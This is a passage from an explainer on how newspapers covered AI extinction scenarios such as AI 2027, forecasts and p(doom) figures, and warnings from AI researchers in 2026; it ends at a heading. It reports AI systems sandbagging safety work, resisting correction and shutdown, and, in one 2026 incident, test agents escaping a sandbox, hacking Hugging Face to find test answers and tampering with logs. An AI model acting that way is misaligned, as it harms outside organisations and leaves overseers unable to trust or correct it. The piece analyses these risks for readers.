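# AI safety scenarios in mainstream newspapers and the charge that they are fantasy

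## What an AI safety scenario is and how newspapers came to report them

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including harm by systems that their makers can no longer control. Some AI safety researchers write scenarios. A scenario is a detailed story of one way its authors think the future could plausibly go, and the best known is *AI 2027*, from April 2025. Many scenarios end in human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and researchers call the chance of either an existential risk. Newspapers report these scenarios and also warnings by individual researchers, such as Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026. Critics, many of them writing in the same newspapers, call the claims sensational, extreme or science fiction.

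Whether the critics are right depends partly on what kind of claim they are answering. Newspapers often fail to distinguish between thought experiments, scenarios, forecasts and personal estimates of the probability of doom, and a sound objection to one may not apply to the others.

### Four kinds of claim

A thought experiment is an invented case that isolates a principle. The famous one in this field is the paperclip maximiser. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence, meaning an AI system better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories, and it resists anyone who tries to change its goal. The case illustrates the principle that great intelligence need not bring humane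 goals with it, so objecting that no sane company would build a paperclip machine does not refute it. Bostrom expected the resistance because a system that pursues X will not rationally become one that pursues Y if the change would make X less likely. He limited this reasoning to systems with a definite top goal, and allowed that humans may not have one. A critic could refute him by showing that intelligence does bring humane goals, or could reply that AI systems have nothing like a fixed top goal. The second reply is serious, since today's systems get their behaviour from training and nobody writes a goal into them.

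A scenario has a plot. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from a 2026 book, the biophysicist Gregory Stock describes one in which AI waits a hundred years while people hand over their vehicles, factories, commerce and homes to it, then switches itself off without warning, and the world goes dark. Authors do not always expect the scenarios they publish, and Stock does not believe this one will happen. He thinks a superintelligence would have little reason to get rid of humans, who already work late into the night to build its server farms.

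To refute a scenario, a critic has to show that some step could not happen, or does not follow from the steps before it, and that no similar step could take its place. A wrong detail does less damage, because nobody expected every detail to come true. Extra detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as told. If a story has ten steps, each 90 per cent likely given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent.

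A forecast is a claim about the future with a probability or a date attached, so it can be scored later. John Thornhill's interview with Bostrom for the Financial Times, *Artificial intelligence* (2016), gives an example that Bostrom had used. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2100. A single outcome cannot refute the 10 per cent, since unlikely things happen. Scoring requires many forecasts, to check whether about one in ten of the events that a forecaster put at 10 per cent occurred. A prediction without a probability is easier to test. Thornhill recalls that in 2014 scientists thought a program would need another decade to beat the best human player at the board game Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in March 2016.

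A p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Coxon put his at about 10 per cent, according to a column in The Irish Times that September, and spoke of the end of the decade. His figure gave survival a probability of 0.9, while a sceptic who said 0.1 per cent gave it 0.999. If everyone is still here after 2030, that will favour the sceptic by only about 1.11 to 1, which is very weak evidence. Extinction would settle the matter, but nobody would be left to record the result. A critic can still challenge the reasons behind a p(doom) or check how the same person's other forecasts turned out. Many people also state the figure with no date or definition of doom, which rules out even the weak test.

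The Irish Times column shows how easily these things are confused. Its writer, who wrote the 2017 book *To Be a Machine*, introduces the paperclip maximiser as a thought experiment, calls it a "scenario" in the next sentence, moves on to Coxon's 10 per cent and finally reads "the apocalyptic scenario" as a metaphor for capitalism. The writer is fair about Bostrom's purpose, calling the case "deliberately absurd". But a reader could come away thinking that Coxon's number rests on the paperclip example, when most such numbers rest on a more general argument.

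### The argument behind most scenarios

AI companies already use AI systems to help with AI research. If the systems become good enough to do that research without people, each generation can build a better one, and progress accelerates. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and it leads to superintelligence. Because the training process is imperfect, the system's goals may differ from the ones its makers intended, a problem known as misalignment. Such a system has a reason to stop people from correcting it or switching it off, because either would keep it from reaching its goals. It is more capable than people, so they fail to correct it or switch it off. They lose control permanently, and they may die if the system's goals require the land, energy or materials that keep them alive.

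The opening steps of the scenario date from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first of them would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints the passage.

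A critic can dispute any step of the argument. AI research may depend on slow experiments and scarce chips as much as on clever researchers, in which case automating the researchers would speed it up less than proponents suppose. Training may produce goals close enough to the intended ones. People may catch a fault while they can still correct it. Thornhill sorted the critics of Bostrom's 2014 book into those who thought the control problem easy or imaginary and those who thought it hopeless, and Bostrom complained that neither camp saw any need to work on it now. Bostrom replied to both that the same precautions make sense "whether the risk is 1 per cent, 80 per cent, or anywhere in between". That seems right for research, which is cheap, but it is much less convincing for costly measures such as halting development, where the difference between 1 and 80 per cent matters a great deal.

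### Reference classes and base rates

Critics often judge these claims by precedent. In statistics, a reference class is the set of past cases to which someone compares a new case, and a base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. Suppose a couple want to know whether their builder will finish their new kitchen late. If 60 of the last 100 kitchen jobs in their town ran late, the base rate is 60 per cent, which is a better starting point than the builder's promise. But perhaps this builder ran late on only 2 jobs out of 10, while 8 jobs out of 10 ran late in houses as old as theirs. The same kitchen now has base rates of 60, 20 and 80 per cent, and anyone who relies on one of them has to argue for that reference class over the others.

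A reference class is harder to choose for AI. The base rate of human extinction from past inventions is zero, but the base rate of extinction when a more capable species meets a less capable one is well above zero. Bostrom warned in 2003 against predicting superintelligence "by extrapolating the history of other technological breakthroughs". If he was right, critics can't rely on past inventions, their most natural reference class, and everyone else loses a way to check predictions of disaster.

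### Who speaks in a newspaper

"The Financial Times said" can mean different things depending on the genre. In a news report, the journalist stays in the background, attributes each claim to someone and looks for a person who disagrees. An example from a broadcaster is the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* (December 2014), which follows the physicist's warning with a response from Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge "for a decently long time". Carpenter, quoted as the optimist, also said that AI might "conceivably" destroy us. Quoting opposing views in this way does not tell the reader how much evidence supports each.

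An explainer sets out what a claim means and how well supported it is. Its writer, a reporter or a specialist, must be accurate and describe the main positions fairly, and may reach a verdict. Within days of Hawking's interview, an academic wrote an explainer for a general audience, *Is Stephen Hawking right?*, in The Conversation. In an interview, the subject does most of the talking, and any balance comes from the journalist's questions and the material placed around the answers. Thornhill, for instance, quotes an unnamed Oxford colleague of Bostrom's who would not have ranked runaway superintelligence among the ten greatest threats to humanity.

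A column gives the opinion of a named writer, who must get the facts right but need not give the other side equal space. An unsigned editorial gives the newspaper's own opinion, which its editorial board usually decides. For example, the BBC's *Newspaper headlines* for 31 May 2023 reports that The Sun ran a news story about civil servants considering a strike and called the idea a "disgrace" in an editorial. A book review gives the reviewer's opinion, but it must describe the book accurately. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran at Oxford, advertised his book with the line "Human civilisation is at stake" from a Financial Times review. The newspaper had printed that line as the reviewer's judgement, and its editorial board had not adopted it.

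### From the science pages to the front pages

Newspapers occasionally reported worries about AI escaping control long before ChatGPT. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and paid online workers to label over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. The share of AI articles that raised loss of control more than tripled after the 1980s, but they found only 231 mentions of it in thirty years. The subject made a front page in 2009, in a story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California.

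In 2014 famous people took up the argument. In May, Stephen Hawking and three other scientists warned in The Independent against dismissing intelligent machines as "mere science fiction". Their article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, appeared while the film *Transcendence* was in cinemas. The film gave the newspaper an occasion to print the warning, but also tied it to Hollywood. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in July, was covered in the books pages and became a bestseller. It then reached the business news because Bill Gates recommended it and Elon Musk tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Some AI experts accused Bostrom of alarmism. In December Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC had asked him about the software that helped him communicate, but the warning made the headline,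 and Thornhill was still quoting it in 2016.

It is hard to say how much these people changed. In *Prometheus Wired*, an essay in New Left Review, Leonardo Impett writes that the public began to see AI as a threat to humanity with the success of Bostrom's book. But reporting on AI was growing anyway. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviews earlier studies that put the first steep rise in AI reporting between 2014 and 2016. Most of those studies found the tone of the reporting positive.

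OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after the release. Coverage rose tenfold, and the articles linked AI with danger more often. The sample leaves out paywalled newspapers such as The New York Times, and Google's search may favour recent articles, which would exaggerate the rise somewhat. Most of the new coverage was not about extinction. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), which analysed Swedish articles, found that most made no argument about risk. Among those that did, short-term risks accounted for most of the growth, while long-term risks grew only modestly.

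The nonprofit Future of Life Institute organised an open letter, dated 22 March 2023, that asked laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed at first, including Musk, and by the end of May more than 30,000 people had signed, Michigan Public (2023) reported. The letter made a specific demand that politicians and companies had to answer, so it was political and business news as well as science news. Because few people at the leading laboratories signed it, editors had a story about outsiders.

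Kevin Roose's New York Times report *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) covers a 22-word statement released on 30 May by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The statement called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said he kept it short because a long list of proposals "dilutes the message". Roose also reported the sceptics' view that AI was too immature to pose an existential threat. The next morning The Times and the Daily Mail led with the story, according to the BBC, as did the i, according to The Independent's *What the papers say*.

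The statement contained no story, date or probability, but front pages made it sound more certain. The Times ran the headline "AI pioneers fear extinction", and a writer for the World Socialist Movement's *Cooking the Books 1* objected that the 22 words do not say this. The objection is partly right, because "fear" is stronger than thinking a risk exists, and the headline did not indicate how likely the signatories thought extinction was. But people who ask for work on a risk of extinction must think there is one, and the article under the headline mentioned only a "possibility".

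By 2024 the argument had shifted to what people should do. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, studied how AI was framed, using newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and 57 interviews with AI professionals. A frame is the angle that determines what a news story treats as the problem and whom it treats as an expert. One of the main disputes they found was whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. Readers had still seen little explanation of how the catastrophe was supposed to come about. In 2023 Roose had written that researchers "sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen". *AI 2027* was an attempt to explain it, and included dates for the events it described.

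## How newspapers reported AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, put *AI 2027* online in April 2025. Five people wrote it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the nonprofit, had left OpenAI because he thought the company was acting recklessly. Eli Lifland held first place on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting contest. Thomas Larsen had founded a group that works on AI policy, and Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it readable, and the team credits him with "the fun parts of the story".

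In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo posted an earlier scenario about the next few years of AI, *What 2026 Looks Like*. The AI 2027 team says he got many things wrong, but he foresaw chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps, as well as training runs costing $100 million and sweeping controls on the export of AI chips. One good forecast is weak evidence of skill, since many people write about the future and reporters hear mostly about the ones who turned out right, but it is more evidence than most AI forecasters could offer.

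The new scenario starts in mid-2025 and goes month by month from January 2027. It follows OpenBrain, a company the team invented to avoid singling out a real one, as it uses each of its AI systems to build the next. Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms, and Chinese spies steal it. By March 2027 the company has a "superhuman coder", which does the job of the best human programmer in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 do a year's worth of AI research every week.

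In AI 2027, Agent-4 is misaligned. OpenBrain trained it mainly to succeed at hard tasks and could reward honesty only where somebody could check the answer, so it pursues research and influence and treats the company's rules as an obstacle. Researchers grow suspicious when adding random noise to the system makes it better at some safety work, as if it had been deliberately doing that work badly. In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to The New York Times, which runs the headline "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns".

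Here the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain fears losing its two-month lead over China, makes a superficial repair and carries on. Later systems take over the economy and the armed forces and kill almost everyone. The psychologist Steven Pinker has used this ending to ridicule the scenario. In the "slowdown" ending, the company goes back to an older system it can trust and uses it to build superintelligence that stays under human control, though the people in control are a tiny group with enormous power.

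The team acknowledged its uncertainty in boxes that a reader has to click open. It wrote that the forecast up to the end of 2026 was much better grounded than the rest, because it mostly extended existing trends, and that the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. It compared guessing the strategy of an AI cleverer than people to guessing the moves of a much better chess player.

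In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought the event was 50 per cent likely to have happened, when they began writing. Before publication Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028, which left 2027 as his mode, the single most likely year. The team considered delaying the story by a year, but decided that the rewriting would take too long and change nothing important. They explained the difference in a footnote, and Alexander subtitled his launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". They did not add a note to the introduction, where most readers would see it, until November 2025.

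### Four versions of the story

Kevin Roose wrote about the scenario for The New York Times the week it came out, and The Star in Malaysia ran his column as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*. Six weeks later another Times columnist, Ross Douthat (2025), questioned Kokotajlo at length in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. In August the BBC World Service made an eight-minute video, *AI2027* (2025). In January 2026 The Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had changed his forecast, and the Irish Examiner ran the story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

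The first three reports open like films. Roose begins "The year is 2027", describes spies and frightened engineers, and then tells readers that these "aren't scenes from a sci-fi screenplay". Douthat asks when Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, will be fully operational, and introduces his guest, Kokotajlo, as "herald of the apocalypse". Kokotajlo replies, "Thanks for that introduction, I suppose." The BBC used AI to generate footage of a utopia in which people barely work. Its narrator states as fact that the world will look like this in about a decade, and only shortly afterwards attributes the idea to a group of researchers. The Guardian opens with a conventional news lead, in which a leading expert "has rolled back his timeline for AI doom".

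Alexander, who worked on the text as a volunteer, had already made it dramatic, so journalists did not have to. In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critic complains that the techno-thriller material about an arms race with China overwhelms the part about safety. That is a fair complaint about the coverage too. Roose mentions the spies and the White House in his first paragraph but never explains why training might produce an AI with the wrong goals. Douthat does cover this, by asking Kokotajlo where the goals come from. Kokotajlo answers with the example of a call-centre worker who seems to want to solve your problem, but whose real aims depend on what the employer pays for.

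Roose sought a sceptical view from Ali Farhadi, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, who said the forecast did not "seem to be grounded in scientific evidence". Roose does not report which evidence Farhadi had in mind. Douthat raised objections himself instead of bringing in an outside critic. He said a superintelligence might design a factory full of robot plumbers, but somebody would still have to find the land, get the permits and build the supply chains, which he would bet on taking five to ten years. Kokotajlo thought it would go faster because governments afraid of China would cut red tape, and the United States had turned car factories into bomber factories within a couple of years during the Second World War. Readers learn much more about the disagreement from this exchange than from Farhadi's sentence.

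The BBC and The Guardian both quoted Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University and a persistent critic of the AI industry's promises. He told the BBC that the scenario was "not impossible, but extremely unlikely to happen soon". The Guardian reported that he had called several of the scenario's conclusions "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". In his own essay, *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, Marcus had used those words only about the leap from Agent-2 to Agent-3. The Guardian also quoted three other specialists, all doubtful, and presented the case for the forecast only through a short post by Kokotajlo.

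Douthat's interview gave the most important caveat within a few minutes, when Kokotajlo said that this was one scenario among many and that he now guessed 2028. Douthat congratulated him on "an extra year of human civilization". Roose put his doubts in the closing paragraphs of his column, where he warned that dramatic forecasts can draw attention away from boring outcomes and that he did not expect progress to be smooth. He left out the mode and the median of Kokotajlo's forecast, though Kokotajlo remembers explaining them to him. Roose did print Kokotajlo's remark that AI would be better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so", so Kokotajlo is partly to blame. The column also treats late 2027 as the end of the scenario and omits both of its endings.

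The BBC World Service video describes the AI wiping out most of humanity before a critic speaks, and it leaves the slowdown ending until after that. The Guardian says in its second paragraph that the AI in the scenario destroys humanity. It notes in the sixth that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines, and the words "in one possible ending" come in the twelfth.

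Roose's headline was the mildest, forecasting "storms ahead" without giving a date. Douthat's interview was also headlined "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". The Guardian kept the word "possible", and the BBC asked whether this was how AI "might" destroy humanity. But the description under the BBC's video called *AI 2027* a paper "predicting that artificial intelligence will go rogue in 2027", and the retellings dropped more of the qualifications. The Week's *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?* moved the catastrophe up to 2027, though even in the race ending people are alive until 2030. In India, Free Press Journal's *Will AI Destroy Humanity In The Next Ten Years?* promised footage of "Exactly How It Will Happen".

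Scholars also left out the caveats. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, wrote that *AI 2027* and a book published the same year both assert that superintelligence "will almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. That assertion does not appear in *AI 2027*, which has two endings, including one in which humans stay in control.

### How a spread of probabilities becomes a date

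Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029 and 10 per cent in 2030, and spreads the other 43 per cent thinly over later years and never. The mode, or most likely single year, is 2027. The median is 2030, because the total probability reaches 47 per cent by the end of 2029 and 57 per cent by the end of 2030. This forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while thinking there is an 80 per cent chance that superhuman AI will not arrive that year.

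After some disappointing results, the forecaster moves 10 points from 2027 to the "later or never" group. The running total is now 47 per cent at the end of 2030 and 55 per cent at the end of 2031, so the median moves by one year, to 2031. The mode also moves by one year, to 2028. But a reporter who compares the old mode with the new median will write that the forecast slipped from 2027 to 2031, and readers will think the forecaster was wrong by four years.

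In January 2026, The Guardian compared the dates in AI 2027 with those from a new forecasting model that the AI Futures Project had published at the end of December. It reported that the team now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027", and superintelligence in 2034. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team objected that The Guardian, The Independent, the Daily Mirror and The Washington Post had all compared its old mode (the most likely year) with the new model's output at median settings. The settings were also Lifland's, which the project's website showed by default, while the articles were about Kokotajlo. Inc magazine went furthest, with the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline", which attributed to Kokotajlo a prediction he had never made.

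The team also published its actual median forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 (first draft of *AI 2027*) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
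| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The words "expert delays timeline" were fair, since Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years in nine months, and Lifland's by about three and a half. The rest of the headline, "for its possible destruction of humanity", was not fair, because the new forecast covered coding ability and AGI. The Guardian's own article mentions that the forecast has no date for the destruction of humanity. When someone asked the team whether its p(doom) had changed, the reply, in the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, was that good technical news and bad political news had roughly cancelled out. A headline reporting that the lead author now expected human-level AI around 2030 instead of 2028 would have been accurate.

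Lifland's median moved 29 years earlier between 2021 and April 2025, and the delay that followed was less than four years.

The team accepted part of the blame because it had not prominently displayed the old medians or the new mode. It wrote to each publication's contact address, and the only publication that replied denied that its article contained a mistake.

The forecasts soon began to move earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August the team moved its dates slightly earlier again. It also said that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it, and admitted that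 it had been unclear about this before. Reports that quote the dates now need to include that condition. The group's next essay, *AI 2040*, is a proposal rather than a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) described it as a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040.

### What the technical critics attacked

Marcus approved of the scenario's aim, which he took to be frightening people into action, but thought it substituted storytelling for evidence. In his best-known argument, he supposed that the dark ending requires eight unlikely events, gave each a 5 per cent chance, and assumed they were independent. The chance of all eight is then 0.05 to the eighth power, or about 4 in 100 billion, and he concluded that he was much more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

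That number is so small mainly because it assumes the steps are independent. If AI does become great at AI research, fast progress becomes much more likely, and so does a race between countries that have noticed. If the first step keeps its 5 per cent chance and each of the other seven has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the answer is about 1 in 2,600, ten million times larger. Marcus is right that this exact path, on this timetable, is very unlikely, but the team had described it as only "one of many possible futures". Lifland told AXRP that they deliberately chose a more detailed scenario at the expense of likelihood, because vague claims are easier to get right but less useful to argue about.

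Marcus's stronger objection is that AI 2027 never explains how each Agent becomes far more capable than the one before. In the scenario, Agent-2 improves because data centres produce artificial training data day and night. Marcus pointed out that this works for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but that nobody knows how to make such data about subjects like the effect of a tariff on the world economy. Makers of driverless cars had used artificial data for about a decade without solving driving. The scenario avoids part of this problem because coding and AI research come first in it and tariffs much later. But researchers also need judgement about which experiments to run, which is harder to check than code. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts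 in this kind of judgement on tasks with verifiable answers. The scenario put OpenBrain's AI at the level of a below-average company scientist in January 2027.

Marcus also noticed that only one of the three forecasters in the timelines appendix gave superhuman coding at least a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2027. Another of the three, the company FutureSearch (2025), recalled six months later that it had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as its co-authors did. Marcus was right on this point, and "2027 was our mode" amounts to conceding it. Kokotajlo has since explained that the team wrote the story and the models side by side, and that the timelines model served mostly as a sanity check on a date that came from his own median.

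Marcus was wrong about coding agents. He expected them to remain in a "just a demo, still being debugged" phase for years, but by September 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code was earning money at a rate of more than $500 million a year.

The criticism that changed the forecast came from a pseudonymous writer on an internet forum, who examined the timeline model in detail in the summer of 2025. One of the model's two methods relied on "time horizons", a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of the longest coding tasks that a system can usually complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The horizons had been doubling at regular intervals, and the AI 2027 team gave a lot of weight to the possibility that the doublings would speed up. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one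 before, then infinitely many doublings fit into 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months, and AI can do coding tasks of any length within five years, however short its horizon was at the start. The critic disputed the reasons for expecting a speed-up and showed that a graph the team had posted on social media did not match the model's usual output.

The team apologised for the graph, dropped one of its arguments for the speed-up, and agreed that it had handled one of its benchmarks inconsistently. It still defended putting numbers on guesses when the data are poor. In July Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections. Neither the BBC's video in August nor The Guardian's report in January mentioned any of this, although it would have told their audiences more than Marcus's "mumbo jumbo" did. Some other opponents had written an article with the team, *Common Ground between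 AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It set out what the two camps agreed on, though Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen still expected AI to transform the world within a decade.

### How the predictions for 2025 and 2026 turned out

The AI 2027 team has graded its own predictions twice, in February and August 2026. For each measurable prediction, it compared the speed of real progress with the speed in the scenario, with 100 per cent meaning on schedule.

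| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rises from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025 | 74.5 per cent |
| Leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| An AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI, by October 2025 |
| Leading US company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |
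| Best Chinese models are about 6 months behind in mid-2026 | About 7 months |
| China starts merging its AI projects into one in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence starts in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that pace, it would start after 32 months, around the end of 2027. They expected growth in computing power to slow, however, and after adjusting for that they put the start in mid-2028.

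Most of the descriptive predictions held up. AI companies advertised agents as personal assistants in 2025, few people used them, and programmers quickly adopted the coding versions. An exception is the prediction that chatbots would have no more episodes as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The team was unsure whether to count this, because users had partly provoked it.

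The August regrade put progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, higher than the earlier grade. The increase came partly from a change in method, because the team had dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores on which it had done badly. The team said its biggest miss was public attention to AI, which had not grown at all in the survey it had chosen to track. It also graded the "China Wakes Up" chapter a miss. If progress continues at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, an automated coder arrives in mid-2027.

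The team graded its own forecast, so the result deserves some suspicion, and it also depends on which projected line the team compares with reality. METR's time horizons were growing at 104 per cent of the pace that the model implied for a 2027 arrival, but at only 66 per cent of the pace on the faulty graph that the forum critic had caught. There is little outside evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed a survey of a wider group of forecasters, but the AI Futures Project helped write the analysis. The surveyed forecasters also expected too much on SWE-bench Verified, forecasting 88 per cent for the end of 2025 against an actual 81, and they underestimated the AI companies' revenues by about half. This suggests that the scenario's errors for 2025 were ordinary and that people with less dramatic expectations made them too.

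Coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it, is the number that matters most for the rest of the story and the hardest to measure. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools from early 2025. A later METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April 2026, estimated 4 times on average, but employees of an AI company have reasons to give high estimates, and METR's first trial suggests that people overestimate their own speed-up. Kokotajlo settled on an estimate of 2 times.

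He then assumed that the gain, meaning the uplift minus 1, doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes the gain a little over four doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026, which puts the date in the spring of 2028. If the starting uplift is instead METR's lowest figure, 1.04, the gain has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes almost nine doublings and moves the date to the spring of 2030. The two-year difference comes from a disagreement about how much AI was helping programmers in the summer of 2026.

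## How newspapers reported the warnings of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were racing to build superintelligence because they believed nobody else would do it responsibly. Newspapers most often quoted his statement that AI's own developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

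Read literally, this is a claim about what AI researchers believe, but many newspapers treated it as a prediction of extinction. Coxon's colleagues confirmed the claim the same night. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of preventing misalignment, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads a team there that studies how to oversee AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

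Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns*, points out that such figures are not new. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent. The typical answer was 10 per cent when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. These must be rough guesses, because extinction through loss of control can't be likelier than extinction caused by AI in any way. Nolan calls the 10 per cent close to Hubinger's figure, but Hubinger's estimate is much more alarming because it covers only ten years, while the survey question set no deadline.

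Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. This was probably the most useful thing anybody said that week, because Hubinger runs the research and knows whether a plan exists, whereas he has no special knowledge of the odds of extinction. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentioned the missing plan in its summary, but most headlines were about killing and gambling.

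Neither man thought the AI systems of the time could wipe out humanity. In a second post, which NDTV quoted, Hubinger wrote that "the risk from present models is low" and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Coxon told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He thought the worst that current models could do was hack into something and damage infrastructure. MercoPress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI "could kill us all"* (2026) added that an AI system could not yet design and train its successor without meaningful human help. The extinction warning therefore depended on a capability that the leading companies were still trying to build.

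### The breach of Hugging Face

Coxon and his colleagues could point to a real incident. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased model when AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from the closed test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Tribune's *TechTonic*, they used exposed login credentials and a security flaw to look for the answers to the test. The Financial Times, whose reporting Asharq Al-Awsat printed in Arabic, described more than 1,000 agents that divided the work over a message board and tampered with logs to hide the cheating. Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the number at 700, citing the news agency AFP. OpenAI's developers did not notice at the time. Anthropic later found three cases in which its own models had got into other organisations' systems.

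The breach supports the misalignment part of the argument, because agents pursued a goal in a way their makers did not want, cooperated, and concealed what they had done. It does not show that people can no longer stop such systems, since OpenAI halted the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and then resumed it under tighter controls. The agents broke into another company's computers to pass a test, not to gain power over anyone, although safety researchers had been expecting this kind of behaviour. Coxon was fairly hopeful, calling the attack a "warning shot" that might persuade American companies to agree on a slower pace.

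### One claim in several genres

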